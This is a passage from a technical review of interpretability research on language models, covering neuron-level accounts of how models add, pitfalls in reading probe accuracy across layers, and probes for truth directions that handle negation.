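The evidence on this is mixed. Arora and colleagues examined some neurons from the agreement circuit by hand, using automatically written descriptions and the texts that most activate each neuron. A neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be". Others show less clear patterns. For example, one in layer 30 activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages.

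In a second experiment, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons with high scores, and they sorted 23 of these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. This is good evidence that some neurons have a role we can understand. But the researchers chose those 23 because their descriptions were particularly meaningful, and the other 234 are still unexplained.

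A neuron can also have a clear role in one task and a misleading general description. In addition problems, the contribution of one neuron in layer 21 identifies sums ending in 1 with an AUROC of 0.999, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The result therefore supports the claim that a small number of MLP activations controls subject-verb agreement on these templates, but not the broader claim that neurons are as interpretable as SAE features.

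### Addition as a clock

Two groups of researchers studied how language models add. They used largely the same models but measured them at different sites, and they reached conclusions that sound incompatible.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. The researchers began with the residual stream at the token for a number and found that it varies with the number in two ways. Part of it grows roughly in a straight line, and part of it repeats with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 and modelled the residual state for a number a as:

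```
h(a) ≈ C × [ a,
             cos(2πa/2),   sin(2πa/2),
             cos(2πa/5),   sin(2πa/5),
             cos(2πa/10),  sin(2πa/10),
             cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]
```

The matrix C turns these nine values into a vector as wide as the residual stream. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they took a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the residual state at a′ with the helix's approximation of the state for a. They then measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. The table shows the gain in logits at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, for addition and for two other tasks:

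| What the researchers patched in | a + b | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual residual state | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual state. It also does better than the nine principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. On the other two tasks the principal components do better, which suggests the residual stream also holds information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

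Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had found in small transformers. On a dial with ten marks, the hand points to 7 for 27 and to 5 for 45. Adding the two angles moves the hand 12 marks, which leaves it at 2, the last digit of 72. A dial with a hundred marks would give 72 directly, but a small error in the angle could turn it into 71 or 73, and dials with fewer marks help to rule those out.

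"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that when GPT-J computes a + b, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

They supported this account by reading neurons before the nonlinearity. They selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total, and the model still completed 80% of the prompts when they mean-ablated the rest. The pre-activations of these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers fitted each one with a sum of cosines and straight lines, then ran the model with the fitted values in place of the real ones. The model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the actual pre-activations.

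This last result supports the Clock less strongly than it may seem to. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the MLP's normalised input. If the residual stream consists largely of waves with these four periods, almost any weighted sum of its coordinates will too. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar point when they call the periods "sensible". The 75% result confirms that the waves keep much of the input the neurons depend on. It can't show how the neurons transform the waves, because that happens at the nonlinearity, one step later.

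### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. They used all four arithmetic operations, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Patching showed that the MLPs in the middle and later layers matter most at the last token, so they examined the neurons there, reading them after the nonlinearity.

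They patched one neuron at a time and ranked the neurons by effect on the answer. Llama 3 8B could answer correctly with only the top 200 or so neurons per layer (1.5%) intact and the others in those layers mean-ablated. For each important neuron, they plotted activation strength as colour on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its column in W_out raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers. For 226 − 68, it therefore slightly raises the score of 158, along with those of the other numbers in that range.

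The researchers listed the types of rule they had seen, such as "the result lies in this range" or "the first number is even". They then automatically matched a neuron to a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts that satisfied the rule met a threshold of 0.6. By this test they could classify 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers). They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of simple rules whose small contributions add up to the right answer, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

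The 91% figure depends on the list of rules. The researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons, and a threshold of 0.6 allows a good deal of mismatch, so we should expect a high share of neurons to match some rule. Their ablations are stronger evidence, because they show that the rules predict which neurons matter for which sums. When the researchers switched off all the neurons matched to one rule, accuracy on prompts that satisfied the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Switching off the neurons matched to any of the rules a prompt satisfies hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons matched to other rules.

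### The same neuron as a wave and as a rule

Many of the two groups' observations could describe the same neurons. Take an imaginary neuron whose pre-activation depends on the sum s as cos(2πs/10), and suppose that it activates only above a threshold of 0.5:

| Last digit of the sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the nonlinearity | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
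| After the nonlinearity | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

This neuron has two correct descriptions, depending on where it is read. Before the nonlinearity, its value is a smooth wave with a period of 10, which a single cosine fits perfectly. Afterwards, it fires only when the sum ends in 9, 0 or 1, which someone could reasonably call a rule.

Longer waves can produce rules about ranges in the same way. A neuron with the pre-activation cos(2π(s − 50)/100) and the same threshold fires for sums from 34 to 66. It also fires for sums from 134 to 166, but someone who tested only sums below 100 would miss this. A wave with a period of 2 in the first number produces the rule "the first number is even".

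A researcher who looks for waves at both sites will still get different answers. The second row of the table contains only one period, but in the third row the cut-off has added others, including a wave with a period of 5 that is about 70% as strong as the one with a period of 10. So a neuron with several periods after the nonlinearity may have received only one.

At the MLP output, the wave and the rule are hard to see in any one coordinate, because each coordinate also contains the contributions of thousands of other neurons. Researchers can see them again only if they know which direction to measure along.

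Llama's neurons are more complicated than this example because its gated MLPs have two vectors before the final multiplication. "The pre-activation" of a Llama neuron is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says which vector it refers to. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b fits the last token less well in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia. They suspect that the gates are responsible and that Llama uses modified or additional algorithms.

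### One algorithm or many separate rules

Connecting waves to rules does not settle the dispute, because the two accounts also disagree about how the neurons work together. In the Clock account, neurons with the same period contribute parts of one angle, and those parts have to fit together. In the bag account, each neuron supports a set of answers on its own, and the order and arrangement of the neurons don't matter.

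The Clock account also has a gap at its centre. To get from waves in a and b to a wave in a + b, a model has to multiply them in some way, for instance with the identity:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B - sin A sin B
```

Here A is 2πa/T and B is 2πb/T for a period T. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest the models use identities like this one, but say they could not isolate the computation. Their evidence shows the helices going in and the combined helix coming out.

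Researchers can follow more of this step in very small models. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a small transformer that has learned modular multiplication, where results wrap around to zero at a fixed number. The model converts multiplication into adding exponents, and its attention and MLP layers together approximately implement the identity above and its counterpart for sines. But a model trained on a single task may solve it differently from one that learned addition from ordinary text.

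*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at this step in a large model. It studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The researchers first searched the residual stream for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. The swaps showed that the model combines the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. For the months question, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the subspace's contents from the months question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14.

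They then found 28 neurons in layer 18 whose columns in W_out point largely into the subspace for the answer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

Feucht and colleagues read these 28 neurons at every point discussed here, so they could compare the results directly. After the nonlinearity, each neuron activates periodically as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. At the output, each neuron writes along directions that encode a wave with the same period as its activations. The directions for each period form a plane, where we can draw each neuron's contribution as an arrow. For 18 + 4, the arrows for a given period add up to one that points to the angle for 22.

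This favours the Clock account for layer 18, since unrelated rules would not be expected to add up to the correct angle. The same neurons can still look like rules when measured at another site. On questions about hours, one neuron with a period of 5 has a gate that activates when the starting hour is a multiple of five. Its other input activates when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. A researcher who saw only these two readings could well classify the neuron as a heuristic.

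The gates may also supply the missing multiplication. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, so one neuron could multiply cos A by cos B and another could multiply sin A by sin B:

```
cos A cos B = ½ cos(A - B) + ½ cos(A + B)
sin A sin B = ½ cos(A - B) - ½ cos(A + B)
```

If the second neuron's column in W_out is the negative of the first's, the terms in A − B cancel and cos(A + B) remains. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to one input through the gate and to the other through the second matrix. On plain addition, though, all 28 respond to both numbers through both matrices, possibly because the model has partly merged the numbers before layer 18. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' contributions add up to the correct angle, but they do not show that the A − B terms cancel, so the trigonometric step remains a plausible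 guess for large models.

The researchers' selection of neurons also limits the conclusion. They chose neurons that write into the subspace for the sum, so they would have missed neurons that follow a rule but write elsewhere. The 86% figure suggests that such neurons matter little in layer 18, but the test left every other layer intact. The researchers also did not analyse how later layers turn the sum into a month or an hour. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the circuit as a truly general algorithm for addition, and adds that this single name covers several interacting parts. That seems a fair reading of layer 18, but not yet of everything the model does between the question and the answer.

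### Other evidence on addition since 2025

Several other recent studies bear on the dispute, though most of their findings fit both accounts.

Arora and colleagues looked for neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B whose contributions depend on the last digit of a sum. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron that separates sums ending in that digit from the rest, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They also searched for neurons that track the sum's remainder when divided by each number from 2 to 9, and found clear examples only for 2 and 5. This matches the periods in the Clock account. But many of the neurons they found in later layers contribute almost nothing unless the sum ends in one particular digit, as we would expect of a rule.

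Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact shared set. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The result counts against the idea that each format has its own heuristics. It is weaker evidence about how the model computes the answer, because neurons from layer 16 onwards in a successful run probably already carry much of the answer.

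Studies of the residual stream have a similar limitation. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes at each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that both the sum and the carries between digits become almost perfectly decodable by about layer 19. Yan takes the order in which information appears as a sign of structured computation rather than memorisation. But a large enough collection of rules could also make both decodable by that layer, and the probes cannot show which neurons produced them.

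A model's mistakes are evidence that doesn't depend on a measurement site. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, examined multiplication errors in small models. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model seems to track parity separately from the digit itself. Either a wave with a period of 2 or a rule about even numbers would explain this. The effect was absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, so it is weak evidence about addition in Llama.

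The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons in layer 18 could compute the sum with something like a clock, and neurons in later layers could convert it to a token with rules such as "the sum ends in 7". Nikankin and colleagues pooled neurons from 16 layers, so they would have seen both kinds and classified them all as rules. Testing this would require reading the same neurons before and after the nonlinearity, one layer at a time. Without that test, "Llama adds with a clock" and "Llama adds with a bag of heuristics" are both too strong. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B account for most of that layer's contribution to sums of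 small numbers, and that their combined output encodes the sum as a set of angles.

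## Choosing a layer and reading a curve of probe accuracy over depth

Researchers often train the same kind of probe at every layer and plot its accuracy against depth. The curve typically rises to a peak or plateau, then falls somewhat towards the last layer. The curve alone does not show that the model works out the property where accuracy rises, stores it at the peak, or discards it where accuracy falls.

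### Information and accessibility

Each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, using the same weights for every input. So the states of all the tokens at layer 20, taken together, can't contain information about the input that the states at layer 19 lacked. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

```
I(Y; text) ≥ I(Y; all tokens at layer 1) ≥ I(Y; all tokens at layer 2) ≥ ...
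```

The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about a property Y. A probe for the U.S. state that Dallas is in may succeed only after the model has looked up in its weights that Dallas is in Texas. But by this measure the information was present from the start, because the word "Dallas" already determines the answer.

The information doesn't disappear in later layers either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in models that read text from left to right, such as Llama, two different prompts give different final states at the last token for almost all possible weights. The model computes that final state from the states of all the tokens at any earlier layer, so those states, taken together, must differ too. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the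 same state, and an algorithm rebuilt the exact text from all the tokens' states at one layer. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so the result could fail if states are deliberately rounded. Still, a fall in probe accuracy at later layers is poor evidence that the model has erased information.

What changes with depth is how easily a probe can reach the information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document. It carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, but it is of little use to someone without the key. They measure usable information, which depends on a family V of permitted probes:

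```
H_V(Y | R)  = lowest average log loss on Y that a probe in V can reach from R
I_V(R → Y)  = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y | R)
```

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary information and can't increase with depth. If V contains only linear probes, it can increase, as it did when the two MLP neurons made it possible to detect whether a and b are equal.

A rising curve shows that a property became easier for one kind of probe to read in deeper layers, but another kind could give a different curve. Ranking probes from simple to complex doesn't solve this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough, so counting a probe's layers doesn't measure how easy the information was to extract.

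### What a single token can gain

Most curves follow one token, whose state can gain information from other tokens through attention. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They probed 16 open models for facts about a word's spelling, both at the word's own tokens in a sentence that doesn't ask about spelling and at the last token of a question such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. They scored each probe by how far it beat simple predictors that use only features of the word, such as which letters it contains.

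With three examples in the prompt, a probe for the number of letters in a word beat those predictors by only 1.9 percentage points at the word's last token, but by 38.3 points at the end of the question. Someone who probed only the word's tokens, at every layer, would conclude that the models don't represent word length.

When the prompt contains no examples, probe accuracy for the last letter, measured at the end of the question, rises twice. It first peaks at about 10% of the model's depth, equally high in small and large models, possibly because attention copies the spelling from the neighbouring word. It rises again past the halfway point, much further in larger models. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it ends up higher than at the word's own tokens, while in the smallest model it stays lower.

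Acharya and colleagues offer three explanations for this excess in larger models. The model may combine information from the word's several tokens, compute something new in response to the question, or rewrite what it already has in a form that suits a linear probe. Their probes can't distinguish between these explanations. They also warn that reporting a single peak over all layers mixes the early bump with the late rise, even though only the late rise grows with model size.

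### Plateaus and falls

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a concept from the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rises fastest, rather than the layer where accuracy is highest, because a layer's high accuracy may come from information computed in earlier layers. The layer with the fastest rise is a better guess at where the model builds the direction that the probe reads, although the score can also rise because the activations are getting larger.

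Layers also differ in how much they change the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems, by comparing the length of what each layer adds with the length of the stream it receives:

```
relative contribution of layer l = ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l-1)‖
```

The ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. Through much of the first half, layers tend to add vectors that oppose what is already in the stream, and from around the middle onwards they tend to add vectors that reinforce it.

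So equal steps along the horizontal axis can represent different amounts of change. In the second half of this model, neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so a plateau across twenty of them is much weaker evidence than twenty separate confirmations. Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a layer in the second half barely affects the computation at later tokens, though it still matters for the prediction at the current one. If a property in the middle of a prompt becomes readable only in those layers, it may appear too late to have much effect on the computation at later tokens.

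A fall can mislead because a property is often a bundle of things. Part of speech is one example. The word "the" is always a determiner, so a probe can read that label from the word's identity, while "run" could be a noun or a verb and needs context. Hewitt and colleagues separated the two parts by giving the probe the word's embedding for free:

```
conditional score = score[embedding + layer l] - score[embedding + zeros]
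```

In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of the language model BERT, the ordinary curve for part of speech declines in later layers, but the conditional curve keeps its level until much deeper in the network. Most of the decline therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read, while what the model inferred from context stays accessible. The correction made no difference for named entities or sentiment, so it doesn't explain every decline in later layers.

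### The BERT dispute

Researchers have long disputed such curves for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence in both directions at once, and it learned by filling in hidden words. Older language software labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

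They used eight labelling tasks and two measures. For scalar mixing weights, a probe reads a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights s(l) in training. For cumulative scores, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement Δ(l) that each layer brought. Both measures give an average layer for each task:

```
centre of gravity = sum of l × s(l)
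expected layer    = sum of l × Δ(l) / sum of Δ(l)     (from layer 1 up)
```

In the 24-layer BERT-large, part of speech came earliest on both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

Comparing tasks by their average layer can make them look like successive stages of processing when they are not. Suppose that only layers 1 and 20 help with either of two tasks. If one task gains 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 20, its expected layer (the average weighted by gain) is 4.8. If the other gains 5 points at each, its expected layer is 10.5. The first task seems to be resolved before the second, but the same two layers resolve both, and the tasks differ only in their share of hard examples.

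Tenney and colleagues' results show signs of this. On many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, which they attribute to examples a probe can guess from shallow cues, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. For some semantic tasks, the weights were nearly uniform. Individual sentences also departed from the pipeline order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, and relabelled it an organisation only after identifying it as the thing that got smoked. Tenney and colleagues claim the pipeline order only on average, and note that probes don't show how the model uses the information they find.

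de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found roughly the same order, but also good reasons not to assign a task to its best layer. At some layers, a probe on that layer alone got worse while a probe on all layers up to that point got better. The layer had made something new accessible and something else harder to reach.

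The researchers then compared word classes within part-of-speech tagging. Probes at all 13 levels of both models labelled the same 85% of words correctly, so the researchers studied the other 1,720. Accuracy on closed classes such as determiners and pronouns rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. A single curve for part-of-speech tagging averages over these classes, so its peak may not be the best layer for any one of them.

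Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested where BERT's word predictions depend on a property, rather than where a probe can read it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property at one layer, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. They then ran the remaining layers of the 12-layer BERT-base and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

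When the input contained the word itself, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 points relative to the control. The decoding curve did not show that layer 11 mattered most, because a probe could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. The result at layer 11 conflicts with the pipeline, which places part of speech in the early layers. For named entities, the late layers mattered most, which is consistent with the pipeline. When a mask hid the word, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12.

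These removal curves are also biased, because later layers can rebuild what the researchers took out. With the word visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46. With the word masked, the model recovered least when the removal was in the early layers. In both settings, the damage was large roughly where the model was least able to repair it. BERT could therefore still be using part of speech at layer 3, even though removing it there has a small effect with the word visible. The method also misses any part-of-speech information that a linear classifier can't find, and it removes whatever correlates with the information it does find.

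The three papers' findings conflict less than their headlines do. On average, probes for part of speech succeed in shallower layers of BERT than probes for coreference, and that result has held up in other versions of the model. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that BERT first tags words, then parses them, then resolves references.

### The best layer depends on how the vector is extracted

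Newer and larger models also show a similarly stable order and unstable location. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten models of up to 32 billion parameters for 58 features of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant a word is. It obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences.

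With the word alone, accuracy varied more between layers and peaked later. With context, the curves were flatter and stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network. The extraction method had about as large an effect as the choice of model. A study that used only isolated words would therefore place word meaning deeper in the same model than a study that used sentences.

The choice of score also affected which layers came out best. Tikhomirova and Wulff preferred selectivity to raw R². In the five bidirectional models, 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 30% by raw R². The order in which features peaked was more robust. Frequency peaked earlier than pleasantness or concreteness across models, even though the exact layers changed.

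The last layer never gave the highest selectivity, and other recent work also finds it a poor default. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) never found the final residual stream to be the best site in nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and suggests reading at about 60% of the depth. That rule won't suit every property. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the best layer for probing social bias in GPT-2 small and BERT-base was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, probably because single words reveal the bias. When the probes were nearly perfect at every layer, the choice of layer hardly mattered.

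### How choosing the best site inflates its score

If a researcher tries many sites and reports the best one, its score is partly luck. Suppose that no site contains any signal, the two classes are equally common, and there are n test items. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√n points. The best of k independent sites will on average score:

```
expected best = 50 + z(k) × 50 / √n        z(32) = 2.07,  z(1024) = 3.25
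```

Here z(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. This gives:

| Test items | Best of 32 layers | Best of 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 52% |

With 100 test items, then, a head with 66% accuracy is what we'd expect from a model that contains nothing of interest.

Scores from real sites aren't independent, which lowers these figures. If the scores for every pair of sites correlate at 0.75, the excess over 50% halves, and the first row becomes 55% and 58%. Scores from layers of the residual stream correlate strongly because each layer contains most of the one before. The inflation is therefore usually worse for heads, which are more numerous and more varied.

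Reporting the best-scoring layer can overstate probe accuracy even when the signal is real. If the true accuracy were 80% at all of 32 independent layers, the best would score about 88% on 100 items, and the curve would appear to peak at an arbitrary layer.

The size of the inflation varies widely in practice. Acharya and colleagues compared the peak over 12 layers with the score from a layer chosen on other data. The peak was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task. They had about 800 examples per task, for which the formula gives 2.9 points if the layers are independent, so a small difference is unsurprising.

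*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that picking a layer on the test data also inflates scores for models of brain recordings, by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this inflation.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 sites in Mistral-7B, including all 1,024 heads, to test whether distances between demographic groups inside the model match distances between those groups' real survey answers. When Robbani shuffled the groups' labels, the best head still reached an average correlation between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the kind of group. With the correct labels, the best head's correlation for groups defined by race and religion was 0.45, but it fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on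 the rest. For education and income it fell less, from 0.68 to about 0.6.

Robbani also patched the heads of one layer at a time with activations from a prompt about another group. For three of the six kinds of group, the layer with the largest average effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing 32 layers. In two of these, a different layer with a smaller but more consistent effect was significant, and in the third no layer was. Robbani concludes that reporting effect sizes alone would have produced "three wrong localisations".

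The correction may still have been too lenient. The 240 test items for each kind of group came from only 12 pairs of groups, and when Robbani counted each pair as one observation, no layer's effect remained significant after correction for any of the six kinds. The sweep therefore casts doubt on the original choices but does not establish the alternatives.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

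The remedy is to choose the layer on data that play no part in the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the training set into five parts, trains probes on four and scores them on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. It then selects the layer with the highest average AUROC out of 32, taking the earliest if there is a tie, before using the evaluation sets.

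When data is scarce, a researcher can also rotate which data is used to choose the layer. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three groups. For each group, they picked the layer that did best on the other two, then averaged the three scores. They acknowledge a small leak, because the probes used to choose the layer were trained partly on the group being scored. A fully nested version would use only the other two groups both to train those probes and to choose the layer.

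Another option is to keep the best score but compare it with the best scores from shuffled labels. Robbani shuffled the labels, recomputed the score at every head, kept the highest, and repeated this 2,000 times. The real maximum counts as significant only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled maxima. A researcher who fixes the layer in advance, for instance at 60% depth, doesn't need to correct for picking the best score, but may miss a better site.

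Held-out selection corrects the score at the chosen site but doesn't show that the site is special. To test that, a researcher can repeat the selection on random halves of the data and count how often the same site is chosen. In Robbani's study, one head in layer 11 was selected in 87 of 200 splits for groups defined by religion and party. For race and religion, no head was selected in more than 22, so identifying a "best" head there would have little meaning.

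A paper should also show the whole curve, with error bars, and mark the layer the researchers chose. Readers can then see whether the peak stands out or belongs to a broad plateau. A second curve from the same architecture with random weights is useful too. In one of the EEG comparisons, the untrained network had the same intermediate peak as the trained one, so training had not produced it.

Suppose a probe on the residual stream is most accurate at layer 14, chosen on validation data, and scores within two points of that from layer 10 to layer 22. It would be fair to report that the property is linearly decodable at the probed token from about layer 10 onwards, with the accuracy at layer 14 as an example. The curve doesn't support locating the representation specifically in layer 14, and claiming that the model computes the property there would require evidence about what that layer's blocks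 write to the residual stream.

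## How the layer decided what was found about truth directions

From 2023 onwards, several groups looked for a truth direction in language models, meaning a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Their conclusions seem to contradict each other. The choice of layer explains a good part of this, because probes at two different layers can both score almost perfectly on simple facts and still handle the word "not" in opposite ways.

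### Four positions

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small nonlinear network to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of two language models. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they did this separately at five layers, each time training on five topics and testing on a sixth. They concluded that a model's hidden states reveal whether a statement is true.

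Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes of this kind, when trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Lima is in Peru", fail on sentences with "not". The probes may have learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a truth direction, using simple, uncontroversial statements and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They chose their site by patching residual states from a true statement into a false one that the model had to label. Patching states at the end of the statement strongly affected the label, and in the 13-billion-parameter model the deepest state with this effect was at layer 15. Linear probes trained there transferred well between very different topics. For example, probes trained on number comparisons labelled Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy.

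*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) argued that one dimension was not enough to explain the failures on negation. In models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, the paper found that true and false affirmative statements separate along one direction and true and false negated statements along another, so the two directions span a plane.

| Study | Model | Layer read | Share of depth |
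|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B | 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of 32 | 50–100% |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | 15 of 40 (12 for plots of cities with their negations) | 38% (30%) |
| Bürger and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |

### Probing every layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer instead of choosing one. They used four chat models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and read the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement. Their nine tasks get harder within each group:

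| Task | What the model must check |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact, such as which country a city is in |
| F1 | One fact with "not" |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | How many of 2 cities are in a given country |
| F4 | How many of 5 cities are in a given country |
| F5 | How many of 6 cities are in each of two countries |
| A1, A2, A3 | An equation with one, two or three arithmetic operations |

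In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on F0 separated true from false F0 statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. A researcher who tested only on F0 would have little reason to prefer one of these layers over another. When Poulis and colleagues tested the same probes on the negations in F1, the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on F0 also worked on F1.

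These probes were not guessing, which would give 0.5. They were reading something closely related to truth, with the sign reversed.

### How a probe gets negations backwards

Following Bürger and colleagues, we can describe the activation for a statement with two directions. The general truth direction G depends only on whether the statement is true. The polarity-dependent direction P also depends on the statement's polarity, which is whether it is affirmative or negated:

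```
activation ≈ average + t × G + t × p × P

t = +1 if the statement is true, -1 if it is false
p = +1 if it is affirmative, -1 if it is negated
```

Here are two invented pairs of statements, with the sign of the reading along each direction:

| Statement | True? | Along G | Along P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi is in Kenya. | Yes | + | + |
| Nairobi is not in Kenya. | No | − | + |
| Nairobi is in Peru. | No | − | − |
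| Nairobi is not in Peru. | Yes | + | − |

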